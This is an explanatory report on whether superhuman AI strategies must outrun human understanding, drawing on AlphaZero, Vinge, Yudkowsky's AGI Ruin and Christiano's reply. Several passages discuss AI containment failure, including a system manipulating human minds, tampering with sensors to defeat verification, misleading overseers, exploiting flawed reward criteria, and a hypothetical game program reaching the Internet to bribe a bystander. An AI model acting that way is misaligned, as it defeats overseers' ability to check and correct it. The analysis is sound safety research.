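# Whether superhuman strategy must be beyond human understanding, and whether narrow AI systems can avoid this

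## What "strategy", "understanding" and "narrow" mean

A superhuman strategy is a way of pursuing a goal that gets better results than the best humans do on a stated task, by a stated measure. Chess has had such strategies since the late 1990s. Go followed in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean professional Lee Sedol four games to one. Experts in computer games had expected this to take at least ten more years. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it.

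People have drawn different lessons from moves like that one. Some think that great strategic skill must be beyond human understanding. Others think people can follow such strategies well enough with help. A third group would avoid the problem by building systems that each do one job. These groups often mean different things by "strategy", "understanding" and "narrow", so this section defines those words.

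### How a machine comes by a strategy

In this report, a strategy is a rule or plan for what to do in each situation to pursue a goal. Researchers in reinforcement learning call it a policy. In this kind of training, a system tries actions, and the training process adjusts it towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. In chess, the reward is usually +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or for any move before the end. The worth of a mid-game move therefore depends on what follows. This is why these systems also estimate a value for each position, which is the reward to expect from there onwards under the current policy.

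Learning by trial and error includes trying actions that look worse. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, gives the example of someone new to a neighbourhood who finds a route to the supermarket and memorises it. That route is safe, but there may be a shorter one, and finding it would take a few wasted trips. A common method is to take the best action found so far 90% of the time and a random other one the remaining 10%.

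For a small problem, the policy can be stored in a table with one row per situation. Go has far too many positions for that, so programmers use a neural network. The network has far fewer adjustable numbers (weights) than Go has positions, so it must generalise from the positions it meets in training to new ones. The resulting strategy can beat a champion, but nobody has written it down as a list of rules. Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Domain-Level Explainability* that this kind of training specifies only the problem and leaves the solution open, which is how a system can surpass the experts. A system rewarded for winning also gets no credit for choosing moves that make sense to people.

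The Go and chess programs also used search and self-play. Search means looking ahead through possible sequences of moves before choosing one. In self-play, the system improves by playing against copies of itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which combined the two. AlphaZero started from random play and was given only the rules.

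1. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the final result, $v$.
2. A search simulates many continuations. It favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried much. How often it visits each move yields a second, usually better, set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
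3. The program picks moves for both sides from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ until the game ends with a result $z$.
4. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the following quantity smaller:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term shrinks as the predicted result approaches the real one. The second shrinks as the network's instant suggestions move closer to what the search found after long calculation. The third only keeps the weights from growing too large. The loop then repeats, with better suggestions to guide the search. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) compares the network and the search to fast intuition and slow deliberation in people. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that the two work best together because a search finds a strong action in one position but carries nothing over to the next, while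 a network generalises across positions.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, a world-champion chess program at the time, and its final version lost none of 100 games against it. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the same loop in an earlier Go program, which won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the method from board games to language model reasoning.

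The loop makes it difficult to fully understand a move. The move depends partly on a tree of variations, which a patient player could in principle work through, and partly on the network's evaluations of the positions in that tree, which come without explanations.

### Five senses of understanding

Suppose that on a Friday afternoon, a navigation app routes a driver off the ring road one junction early and through an industrial estate, adding two miles to the trip. Does she understand the route?

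If she could have said beforehand that the app would send her that way, she can predict the move. If the route surprises her, but she looks at the map and sees at once that the estate road skirts a retail park where Friday traffic backs up, she can recognise that the move is good. If a month later, in another town and with a dead phone, she leaves a main road early to get round a shopping centre, she has learned the idea and can use it herself. She can check the move without knowing the idea behind it, by taking the detour while a colleague takes the usual road and comparing their times after ten Fridays. The last sense, reading the mechanism, belongs to an engineer who knows that the app estimates a travel time for each stretch of road and adds them up, and who can find the figures that made the estate route come out faster.

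Any one of these can fail while others hold. Prediction fails most easily. After losing to OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team video game Dota 2, the professional William Lee said that he had never seen anyone play some of its moves, but that they made sense once he saw them. Andrulis and colleagues quote his reaction: "why aren't we doing that?" He said players now "pretty much just copy" the style. He recognised and learned moves he could not have predicted. From here on, "inhuman" describes strategies like this, which skilled people would not have found, whether or not they can understand them once shown. A superhuman system's strategy need not be inhuman throughout. AlphaZero, for example, independently found each of the twelve most common human chess openings.

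People can check that a strategy works without recognizing why it does. If a detour saves a driver nine minutes every Friday, she has good grounds for taking it even if she can't see why it's faster. Similarly, a hundred-game match can justify trusting a chess program's strategy as a whole, but it gives very little evidence about any single move.

Checking can fail too, which people tend to forget because it is so easy in games. The driver cannot take both routes on the same afternoon, and a plausible story about the retail park may persuade her of something false. Andrulis and colleagues argue that a representative test of performance is often impossible for complex strategies in the real world. They also note that some researchers judge an explanation by whether it lets people predict what the system will do. This assumes that people can already tell what the right action is, which the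 experts could not do with move 37.

Learning has the best-developed test of the five. In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie ranked learning machines in three levels. A weak learner improves its own performance from data. A strong one also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong one passes it on in a form that measurably improves human performance. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) states that, on this view, a developer's claim that a rule is interpretable counts for nothing until people have used the rule correctly.

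A strategy that can be stated may still be hard to teach. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Lun Ai, 2020) reports that machine-learned rules helped people learn simple two-person games only when the rules fitted a "cognitive window", roughly what a learner can take in and use. People given such rules did significantly better than those who learned alone, while people given rules outside the window did significantly worse. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that explanations written by language models were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits. A grandmaster may also understand an idea that a club player cannot, so any claim that "people" cannot understand a strategy has to specify which people, and after how much teaching.

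*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates three senses of reading the mechanism. The first is understanding the training procedure, for instance by proving that it will settle on a unique answer. The second is understanding each part of the trained model. The third, which Lipton calls simulatability, is holding the whole model in mind and stepping through its calculation in reasonable time. AlphaZero's loop fits on a page, but reading that page does not reveal AlphaZero's next move. Size is part of the obstacle. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps its decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth, and Lipton notes that a big enough tree or rule list can be more opaque than a compact neural network.

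Lipton adds that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. A grandmaster who explains a sacrifice gives an account after the fact, without describing what her neurons did, but it may still help a student recognise and learn the idea. Anyone who demands a readable mechanism from machines is therefore holding them to a higher standard than anyone has applied to human strategists. There may be good reasons for that standard, but it has to be argued for separately.

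### Where the extra skill comes from

How hard a superhuman strategy is to understand should depend on what makes it superhuman. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to teach AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters. They distinguish three sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over knowledge people already have, and knowledge people do not have.

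The navigation app could draw on any of them. It might compare ten thousand routes by travel time, the same standard the driver uses. It might combine two facts that every local knows, such as the school's closing time and the phasing of a traffic light, in a way no local had thought of. Or its network might respond to a pattern in traffic that drivers have no concept for. In the first case, each step is familiar to the driver, and she could check any one comparison but not all ten thousand. In the second, a one-sentence explanation would probably be enough. She needs a new idea only in the third case, and there may be no existing name for it.

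*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, describes early chess engines as built on human knowledge and superhuman because they could consider vastly more variations than a person. It is less clear that computing power explains AlphaZero's strength. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching about 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Its search was still far larger than any human can manage, and its training used thousands of specialised chips to generate games.

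The other two sources are hard to tell apart in practice, and Schut and colleagues call both "superhuman knowledge" without trying to separate them. One of their examples shows the difficulty. In a position where most players would attack a weakened king, AlphaZero pulls its queen back to regroup on the far side of the board. The plan is slow and gives the opponent time, but it is the only one that keeps the advantage. Chess players have words for everything in the plan, but the judgement that it applies here is foreign to them. Schut and colleagues say that the concepts they found often combine known chess concepts in ways that depart from traditional principles, which sounds more like recombination than alien knowledge. Evidence that people can learn such plans would therefore bear only weakly on whether they can learn ideas of the third sort, if there are any.

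### Narrow and general

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes ranking AI systems by level on two separate scales: performance, which is how good a system is at a task, and generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it handles. A narrow system handles a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", while a general one handles a wide range, including learning new skills. AlphaZero and Stockfish are at the top of the performance scale, because they play better than every human, but at the bottom of the generality scale. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) likewise does not count AlphaGo as a superintelligence, because it is superhuman in only one domain.

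Neither scale has a natural dividing line. Genewein and colleagues treat general intelligence as a continuum, and they expect real systems to have jagged profiles, far above people at some tasks and below them at others. The size of a "set of tasks" also depends on how the tasks are counted. Chess is one task, but running a hospital's supply chain could count as one or forty.

The word "narrow" is also ambiguous, because it can describe a system's training, competence or use. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building general superhuman systems, defines narrow AI as AI trained for a specific task or family of tasks. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) focuses on competence, describing a narrow system as one that people usually need to reprogram if its context changes a little. Morris and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from how people deploy it.

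AlphaZero is narrow in training, competence and use. Its learning algorithm is general, since the same code mastered chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game. A large language model sold only as a chess tutor is narrow in use but not in training or competence. A system trained only to win negotiations could in principle learn a good deal about people and become more widely competent than its training suggests. Here "narrow system" means one trained and used for one task or a small family of tasks, however broad its competence turns out to be.

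The first dispute is whether every strategy that beats the best humans in a rich domain must be one that skilled people cannot understand, even after teaching, and in which of the five senses. A rich domain is too large and irregular for people to search fully, and its known rules put no firm limits on what can happen. The second dispute concerns two systems that are equally superhuman at the same task, one narrow and one general. The questions are whether people can predict, recognise, learn, check or read the narrow system's strategy any more easily than the general one's, and whether a narrow system could reach that level of skill at all in the tasks that matter most outside games.

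## The argument that superhuman strategies must outrun human understanding

The best-known case that great strategic skill must leave people behind comes from two writers. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction author, gave an early version. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later developed it into an argument about AI. Neither wrote it down as a single proof, but their premises can be put together like this:

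1. Anyone who could foresee every move of a stronger player could play as well as that player. So people cannot foresee the moves of a superhuman system.
2. Nearly all real-world tasks lie in rich domains, where people can neither survey all the options nor rule out the ones they haven't thought of.
3. In a rich domain, a more capable system will know facts that people don't, and it will build strategies on them. People shown such a strategy in advance would not see why it should work.
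4. The system's concepts need not resemble human ones, so there may be no explanation of those facts that people could follow.
5. Training rewards results. A strategy gains nothing by being understandable, so training favours the best one it can find, whether or not people can follow it.

If all five premises hold, people should expect a system that is superhuman in a rich domain to use strategies they cannot understand. But the premises concern different senses of understanding, and some have much better support than others.

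### Foreseeing the moves

When Vinge tried to write a story about a mind greater than a human one, the editor John Campbell rejected it: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't give a character a brilliant plan without first thinking of the plan. Vinge (1993) made the same point about forecasting in *Technological Singularity*. Writers who tried to extrapolate technology felt "an opaque wall across the future", because past a certain date the inventions would come from minds better than theirs.

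Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a website whose AI pages are largely Yudkowsky's work, applies the idea to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If a club player could always predict Deep Blue's moves, she could play as well as it does by making the move it would make in her position. She isn't that strong, so she can't always predict its moves. Deep Blue's programmers gave up their ability to foresee its moves when they made it stronger than themselves.

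Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the conditions that the domain must be too complicated for perfect play and that the person must predict without help from a machine. A reader objects in a comment under the article that Deep Blue is only a program, so a person could work through its calculations on paper and find the exact move. That is true, but the reader concedes that it would take an unfeasible amount of time. The person would also be acting as the computer, and might find the right move without understanding why it was good.

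Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents the argument as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions and would be as smart as it is, but by definition it is smarter than any person. The proof rules out only flawless prediction, and Yampolskiy allows that people may predict such a system better than chance. If a player could foresee 95% of a program's moves, with each guess independent of the others, she would get through a forty-move game without a wrong guess only about 13% of the time. She might lose nearly every game to the program and still have a very good idea of how it plays.

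An observer can also predict a result without predicting the moves that lead to it. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city unfamiliar to Yudkowsky. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive because his friend knows the roads and wants him to catch the flight. Arbital makes a similar point with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities an onlooker would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves in that position. The onlooker therefore makes the same predictions for both players. But if Deep Blue plays a move she thought unlikely, she concludes that she has missed something, whereas she takes the same move from RandomBlue for a blunder.

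Her confidence about the result depends on knowing what the player wants. In chess the goal is known in advance, as it is when a friend promises a lift to the airport. But a passenger who is wrong about where the driver means to go will also be wrong about where the car stops, however skilled the driver is.

So the first premise holds for exact prediction by unaided people, but this does not show that they would fail to understand a move once they saw it. Thermostats are easy to understand, yet a reader commenting on *Belief in Intelligence* notes that with one set to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature indefinitely but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a system less competent than people can also be unpredictable if it searches among options that they find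 hard to handle. Yampolskiy says that unpredictability is related to incomprehensibility but is not the same thing.

### Which domains are rich

Even prediction is possible in a simple enough setting. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because that person can also play perfectly. The argument is therefore limited to rich domains.

Richness depends on the searcher and comes in degrees. Tic-tac-toe on paper is near the poor end, followed by chess and Go if only the moves on the board count. The human brain, the Internet and the physical world are at the rich end.

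Chess is complex only because it has too many possible games for anyone to search fully. Its rules are complete and public, so when a chess program surprises a grandmaster, it has found a consequence of rules she already knows. Board games are therefore good evidence about what happens when a space is too big to search, but poor evidence about what happens when a system uses laws that people don't know.

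People playing a game in the real world can also act outside its rules. A chess player could bribe the opponent, drug him, or move a piece while he looks away. Arbital goes further with a deliberately silly example, in which a tic-tac-toe program makes its transistors work as a radio, reaches the Internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face. Every game program runs on a physical machine, so its domain extends as far as that machine's connections to the rest of the world.

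Yampolskiy quotes two counter-arguments from Arbital's own pages, both suggesting that human knowledge of the world can limit such surprises. The first is that people know some domains very well. Chemists have measured the rules of chemistry with great precision and know how they arise from the physics of molecules, so they can be confident that even an arbitrarily smart system could not turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. The second uses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why there is no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. If physics permitted some spectacular trick such as travel faster than light, the absence of visitors would be even harder to explain. Their absence is therefore weak evidence that the trick does not exist, which loosely limits what any intelligence could do. Yampolskiy also quotes Michael Nielsen, who argues that people can use the laws of physics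 to exclude some possibilities even for a world dominated by AI.

These replies count against the idea that anything might happen. They count less against the argument about strategies, because they limit what a strategy can achieve much more than how it achieves it. An air conditioner, for example, breaks no law of physics. Similarly, knowing that nobody will make gold from lead in a flask doesn't help a chemist follow an unfamiliar synthesis of a compound that chemistry does allow.

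### The air conditioner

Suppose someone asked a woman in the tenth century how people might one day cool their houses. She could suggest building somewhere cooler, or running water from a stream through the living room. Thinking harder would not lead her to an air conditioner, because it depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody in her time knew. Even if she saw the blueprint, she would have no reason to expect the machine to produce cold air.

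Arbital sets the example in the eleventh century and uses it to explain "strong cognitive uncontainability". A system has this property when it knows facts that people lack and can use them to form strategies that people would not recognise in advance as successful, even if they were shown the plan. Plain uncontainability means only that people can't foresee what the system will do.

The example is a good one because it really happened between two groups of human beings, but it has limits. In Arbital's version, nobody runs the machine or explains it. If someone switched it on, the woman would feel the cold air within minutes, so she could check that it works. She could also learn what happens to a gas under compression if someone taught her. Her brain is capable of this, since a baby born in the tenth century and raised today could grow up to repair air conditioners.

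That weakens the historical argument for strong uncontainability, at least as an argument that people could never understand superhuman strategies. In the form Yampolskiy quotes, the argument is that the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth, although everyone involved was *Homo sapiens*, and that the present generation has no good reason to think itself the first to know the true laws of the universe. This is a fair reason to expect some laws to remain undiscovered. But people in both centuries had the same brains, so the gap between them was one of knowledge, which teaching can close.

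A gap that teaching could not close would have to be more like the one between species. Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which differs in kind. He imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. If the gap between people and a machine were like the gap between dogs and people, teaching would not help people understand the machine's strategies.

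Vinge admits that it is hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. His comparison with dogs describes a possible gap, but offers no evidence that one exists between people and any particular machine. The comparison is also imperfect because people, unlike dogs, have language and writing. They can follow a proof over several years, divide it among colleagues, and carry out any specified calculation on paper. These abilities may not be enough to understand every strategy.

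### Six points from *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky's fullest statement is *AGI Ruin* (2022), republished by MIRI, a long numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. Six of the points concern whether people could follow what such a system does:

- **Point 28.** The system is smarter than people in the domain where they use it. It considers options that they don't, so they can't check all the possibilities it examines or see all the consequences of its outputs.
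- **Point 29.** Its outputs act on the real world, which people know only in part. They can't tell by inspecting an output whether the consequences will be good.
- **Point 30.** If people can't already carry out some very powerful act, a system that can must have worked out things they don't know. They will then be unable to work out all the results of its plan.
- **Point 32.** Words expose only the surface of human thought. Developers therefore probably can't make a powerful system purely by training it to imitate what people write, unless the system contains an inner intelligence that works people out.
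- **Point 33.** The system does not think with human concepts. It is "utterly alien on a staggering scale".
- **Point 36.** People understand the human mind very poorly. A system that attacked through it could win by "magic", as an air conditioner would be magic to the thirteenth century.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects anonymous verdicts on the whole list from eight members of the team. Points 28 and 36 were among those with the most agreement, and points 30, 32 and 33 were among the most controversial. The sample is small and comes from one laboratory. According to the post, respondents also often agreed with a point as stated but disagreed about how much it mattered.

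Point 28 is hard to dispute, and nobody on the team commented on it. It is a claim about *all* the options, though. No grandmaster could review every position that AlphaZero searches, but she may need only a handful of them to understand one queen move. Whether a few reasons are enough to understand a strategy has to be judged for each strategy, and can't be inferred from the size of the search that produced it.

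Point 29 also applies to human plans. A finance minister can't trace every effect of a new tax, even if she designed it and fully understands its purpose. So point 29 is a good reason not to approve a plan merely because it reads well, but it doesn't settle whether people can understand the plan's idea. One DeepMind respondent strongly agreed with the point, especially for consequences that are hard to observe or to attribute to the system. Another mostly agreed, but thought that people might be able to judge the reasoning behind an output when they can't judge its consequences directly.

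Much of the argument depends on point 30, where Yudkowsky writes that if people can fully understand all the effects of an AI's actions beforehand, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that domain. The actions he has in mind are "pivotal acts", which are drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all the specialised chips that AI runs on. One respondent disagreed, arguing that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Another rejected the idea of a pivotal act.

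People may be unable to do something because they lack an idea, but they may also lack time, money or skilled workers. A million competent programmers could repair a great deal of the world's faulty software without knowing anything that programmers don't know now. That would be superhuman in Vinge's weak sense, yet a patient person could follow any single repair. Point 30 is strongest when people lack knowledge. Even then, on Yudkowsky's account, the system must know at least that a certain sequence of actions leads to the desired result, and people may be able to understand that once someone tells them and explains why.

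Points 32 and 33 concern what happens inside the system. Point 32 is meant to rule out the possibility that a system could become powerful just by imitating human writing, in which case its thoughts might stay close to human ones. One respondent mostly agreed but called the point misleading, saying that typical plans don't depend on imitating human thought. Current training doesn't rely on imitation alone. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes how developers first train large models on vast amounts of Internet data and then use reinforcement learning to teach skills such as mathematics and coding.

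*AGI Ruin* offers no experiment to support the claim that the concepts are alien. Its example is GPT-3, a language model from 2020, whose inner workings nobody could read at the time. But being unable to read a mechanism does not show that its contents are strange. Among the DeepMind respondents, one agreed with the claim for highly intelligent systems, two called the matter unclear, and one disagreed because of the "natural abstraction hypothesis", the conjecture that different minds studying the same world tend to arrive at the same concepts. Whether the concepts are alien is an empirical question, and much of the fourth premise depends on the answer.

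Point 36 is more persuasive than the air conditioner example alone because it names a domain whose laws people don't fully know, their own brains. Yudkowsky lists optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis and mania as signs that the brain responds to inputs in ways nobody would have guessed. A strategy could exploit such a response, and people might see every word the system wrote without knowing why the words had their effect. The DeepMind team agreed with this point, but summarized it as the claim that human flaws make containment difficult. A person can accept that claim without accepting that the winning strategy would look like magic.

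### What training rewards

The earlier premises concern what a superhuman system could do, while the fifth concerns what training makes it likely to do. A reward for winning gives a system no credit for being understood. Plaat places AlphaGo among the weak learners, the lowest of Michie's three classes.

A formula makes the claim exact. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all strategies open to the system, and let $H$ be those that people can understand, in whichever sense is under discussion. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward that strategy $\pi$ earns. The gap between the best strategy of all and the best understandable one is

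$$\Delta = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi) \;-\; \max_{\pi \in H} J(\pi) \;\geq\; 0.$$

The gap can't be negative, because every strategy in $H$ is also in $\Pi$ and removing options never improves the best one. The gap is zero whenever people can understand at least one of the best strategies, as they can in tic-tac-toe.

Vinge made a similar claim in 1993 about rules built into a superhuman mind to control it. He thought that any rules strict enough to work would leave the machine "clearly inferior" to one without them, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous machines. "Clearly" implies a large gap, but the formula gives only the direction of the gap, which could be as small as one part in a million.

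The way training works also limits what the formula proves. Training finds a strategy that did well in a limited search, not the best strategy in $\Pi$, and the one it finds may be worse than the best understandable strategy.

The second is that $J$ measures reward, which may differ from what the designers wanted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an unexpected strategy may satisfy both the formal criterion and the real requirements, or may score highly by exploiting a missing constraint or a weakness in the measurement. If the top strategy in $\Pi$ exploits such a flaw, part of $\Delta$ is not a real loss. People who insisted on strategies they understood would give up some reward but might get more of what they wanted. The paper adds that a more capable system can find both better solutions and better ways to exploit a poor criterion, so people can't tell which they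 have from the system's greater skill alone.

### A thousand strategies

The chance that the best strategy is beyond human understanding depends on what share of the possible strategies people can understand. Suppose people can understand 100 of the 1,000 possible strategies for a task, and that these are on average no better or worse than the rest. Then there is a 90% chance that people can't understand the best strategy, because they can't understand 900 of the 1,000.

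How much people lose by keeping to their 100 strategies depends on how quality is distributed. If it is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of $n$ strategies has an average quality of $n/(n+1)$. That is 0.999 for the full 1,000 and 0.990 for the 100, a difference of about 0.009, which almost nobody would notice.

Now suppose that quality has a heavy tail, with many mediocre strategies and a few far better ones. A standard example is the Pareto distribution with exponent 2, where the chance that a strategy's quality exceeds $x$ is $1/x^2$ for any $x$ above 1. The best of $n$ strategies then has an average quality close to $\sqrt{\pi n}$, where $\pi$ is now the number 3.14, so the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 times as good as the best of 100.

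| Spread of quality | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, from 0 to 1 | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Heavy tail (Pareto, exponent 2) | 5.7 | 17.7 | 56.1 |

In both cases the best strategy is nine times as likely to be one that people can't understand as one they can. That gives developers a strong reason to use it only in the heavy-tailed case. Which case is more realistic presumably depends on the task. A board game caps the reward at a win, while in drug discovery one idea may be worth a hundred ordinary ones.

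The example shows a pressure towards strategies that people can't understand. The disputed claim is the stronger one that *every* strategy better than the best humans' is beyond their understanding. To test it, the example also needs a number for how well people played before the system showed them anything. If their level were measured afterwards, the claim would be true by definition, because a strategy that people have fully learned no longer beats them.

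Suppose the best players have discovered 10 of the 100 strategies they could understand, again selected at random, and use the best of the ten. On average, about 90 of the 1,000 strategies would beat it. People could understand about 8 of those 90, and there is a 90% chance that they could understand at least one. These figures hold for both distributions. A system that picked one of the 90 at random would pick one that people could not understand about 91% of the time, so Yudkowsky's expectation would usually come true, though it would not have to.

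The best of the 100 strategies people can understand sets a limit, and a sufficiently skilled system must exceed it unless the very best strategy is among those 100. The disagreement is about how far this limit lies above present human play, which depends on the sense of understanding. For exact, unaided prediction, it is no higher than present human play, since by Vinge's argument a person who could foresee every move could already play that well. For recognising, learning and checking, the argument doesn't establish where the limit is. Teaching can also raise it. If lessons increased the number of understandable strategies from 100 to 200, the best of them would go from 0.990 to 0.995 with the even spread, and would improve by about 41% with the heavy tail.

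The assumption that understandable strategies are no better or worse than others may also be wrong. *AGI Ruin* itself contains an example of an excellent, easily understood idea that experts took decades to adopt. For most of the first decades of neural networks, programmers passed each unit's signal through a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve that worked badly in networks with many layers. Its later replacement, ReLU, keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. It works much better and is simple enough for a schoolchild to apply. Yudkowsky uses this example to explain what he thinks AI safety lacks. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that actually work, they could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months.

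## The argument that people can follow superhuman strategies

Yudkowsky's textbook from the future would help only if people today could understand ideas they had failed to find themselves. His critics think people usually can understand such ideas, including ideas that come from a machine. Some make claims only about the systems likely to come first, but one makes a claim about every possible mind.

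### Judging work that one could not have done

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to *AGI Ruin* in 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He lists nineteen points of agreement and twenty-seven of disagreement, and warns that he states most of the disagreements without argument.

His disagreement with Yudkowsky does not depend on machines staying close to human ability. He expects AI systems to become "wildly superhuman", with no strong technological obstacle around the human level to slow them down. He also accepts that people would have very little chance of keeping control over extremely powerful systems with the wrong goals.

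The argument does depend on people being able to check what a system proposes. Yudkowsky holds that people could not verify the powerful acts a system might propose, including contributions to AI safety research. Christiano calls this probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in virtually every field of research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation".

Suppose a system proposes a new electrolyte for batteries. A chemist who could never have thought of it can still build a cell, charge and drain it a thousand times, and measure how much capacity is left. The test might take her a few months, while finding the electrolyte could have taken a career. But she hasn't learned why the electrolyte works, so the example supports the argument for only one of the five senses of understanding. Christiano also appeals to experience, nearly all of which is of people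 checking other people's work.

Christiano lists some cases where checking would fail in a footnote, drawn from his centre's work on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a system to report what it knows. A system might tamper with the sensors that people rely on, using facts so unfamiliar that people could study its plan for a very long time without noticing. A harmful action might also have no effects that people could recognise for many years. An electrolyte that slowly eats through the casing and starts fires in year twelve would pass the chemist's test. Christiano also allows that training may find opaque models of the world more efficiently than anything like human science could. Even systems that were trying to help would then know things that people don't.

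He and Yudkowsky therefore agree that some plans could have dangers people would not recognise, but they disagree about how soon such plans would matter and how much people could do about them.

Christiano suggests searching for AI systems that raise compelling objections to each other's proposals. If one system objected that the electrolyte attacks aluminium, the chemist would not have to think of corrosion herself. She would only have to judge the claim, which she could test by leaving a strip of foil in a jar of the electrolyte. This approach fails if systems learn to mislead people before they learn to do good research. Christiano reads Yudkowsky as expecting systems to be very good at manipulating people by the time they can do anything decisive. Christiano thinks either ability could come first, but leans towards research because developers would train systems mainly for that.

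### Better without being stranger

Christiano also calls Yudkowsky "wildly overconfident" in expecting AI to be very alien. A system might know much the same things as people, only slightly better, or it might know less and make up for it with speed.

Christiano gives several reasons. Predicting what people do provides very quick feedback, so a system may learn much of how to think from it, even if language shows only the surface of human thought. The system's scientific knowledge may come from an explicit process of reasoning and inquiry, which people would recognise even if the mind behind it were strange. And because AI is fast and cheap, it could transform the world before it understood much that people don't. As part of this argument, Christiano had written that such systems would make human safety researchers obsolete while still being worse than people in many ways, but he agreed that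 this was incorrect when a commenter questioned it.

Christiano expects early systems to carry out impressive projects by combining many smaller tasks, each with quick feedback. This is close to Vinge's weak superhumanity. People could presumably follow many of those tasks one at a time, whether or not they understood the whole project.

People can differ greatly in skill without differing in the concepts they use. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), which reviews research on expertise, describes a forecasting contest whose best entrants beat professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. These "superforecasters" had no special expertise in most of the topics, yet they predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other entrants predicted events 100 days away. A central part of their method was to list what would have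 to happen for the answer to be yes or no, then weigh each factor. Anyone can follow a forecast made this way, even if they could not have made it themselves. Both groups were human, so the contest shows only that a skill gap of this kind is possible.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes the much stronger claim that people can explain anything that can be explained.

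*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum post, reproduces the central passage of this argument, in which Deutsch answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that human brains might be unable to understand parts of reality, as chimpanzees' brains cannot understand quantum theory. Deutsch replies that if people lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, just as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something that automation could not supply, part of the world is not explicable. He writes that believing this is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural" and no better founded than the myth of Persephone.

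He also guesses that every real AI would be a person, meaning a general-purpose explainer. It might think faster than humans, but it could not understand anything that they could never understand.

Deutsch would not count AlphaZero as a step towards AI, because its ability is specialised. In remarks reported in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he describes human thinking as mainly choosing motivations, and science as guessing at explanations and criticising them. On this view, a chess program has a strategy but no explanation of it to pass on, so people will have to create any explanation themselves. Deutsch claims that they could, but this does not imply that the machine will help them.

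Commenters under the post attack the part about speed and memory, arguing that a truly universal computer needs unlimited memory and people don't have it. Another commenter replies that people can make more whenever they need it. One commenter raises a better objection, that computing something differs from understanding it. A person who worked through Deep Blue's calculations on paper might not see why the resulting move was good. But Deutsch could accept this, because he treats missing computing power and missing understanding as separate cases. His argument therefore depends mostly on the second case, where he says that a limit on human understanding would make the world inexplicable.

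The philosopher Colin McGinn had already described how that could be false. In 1989 he argued that a mind can be "cognitively closed" to a property, meaning that the mind's ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. A rat's mind is closed to things that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey's mind to things that people can grasp. McGinn thought that people are closed to whatever property of the brain gives rise to consciousness. He considered that property an ordinary part of nature, with an explanation that human minds are not built to understand.

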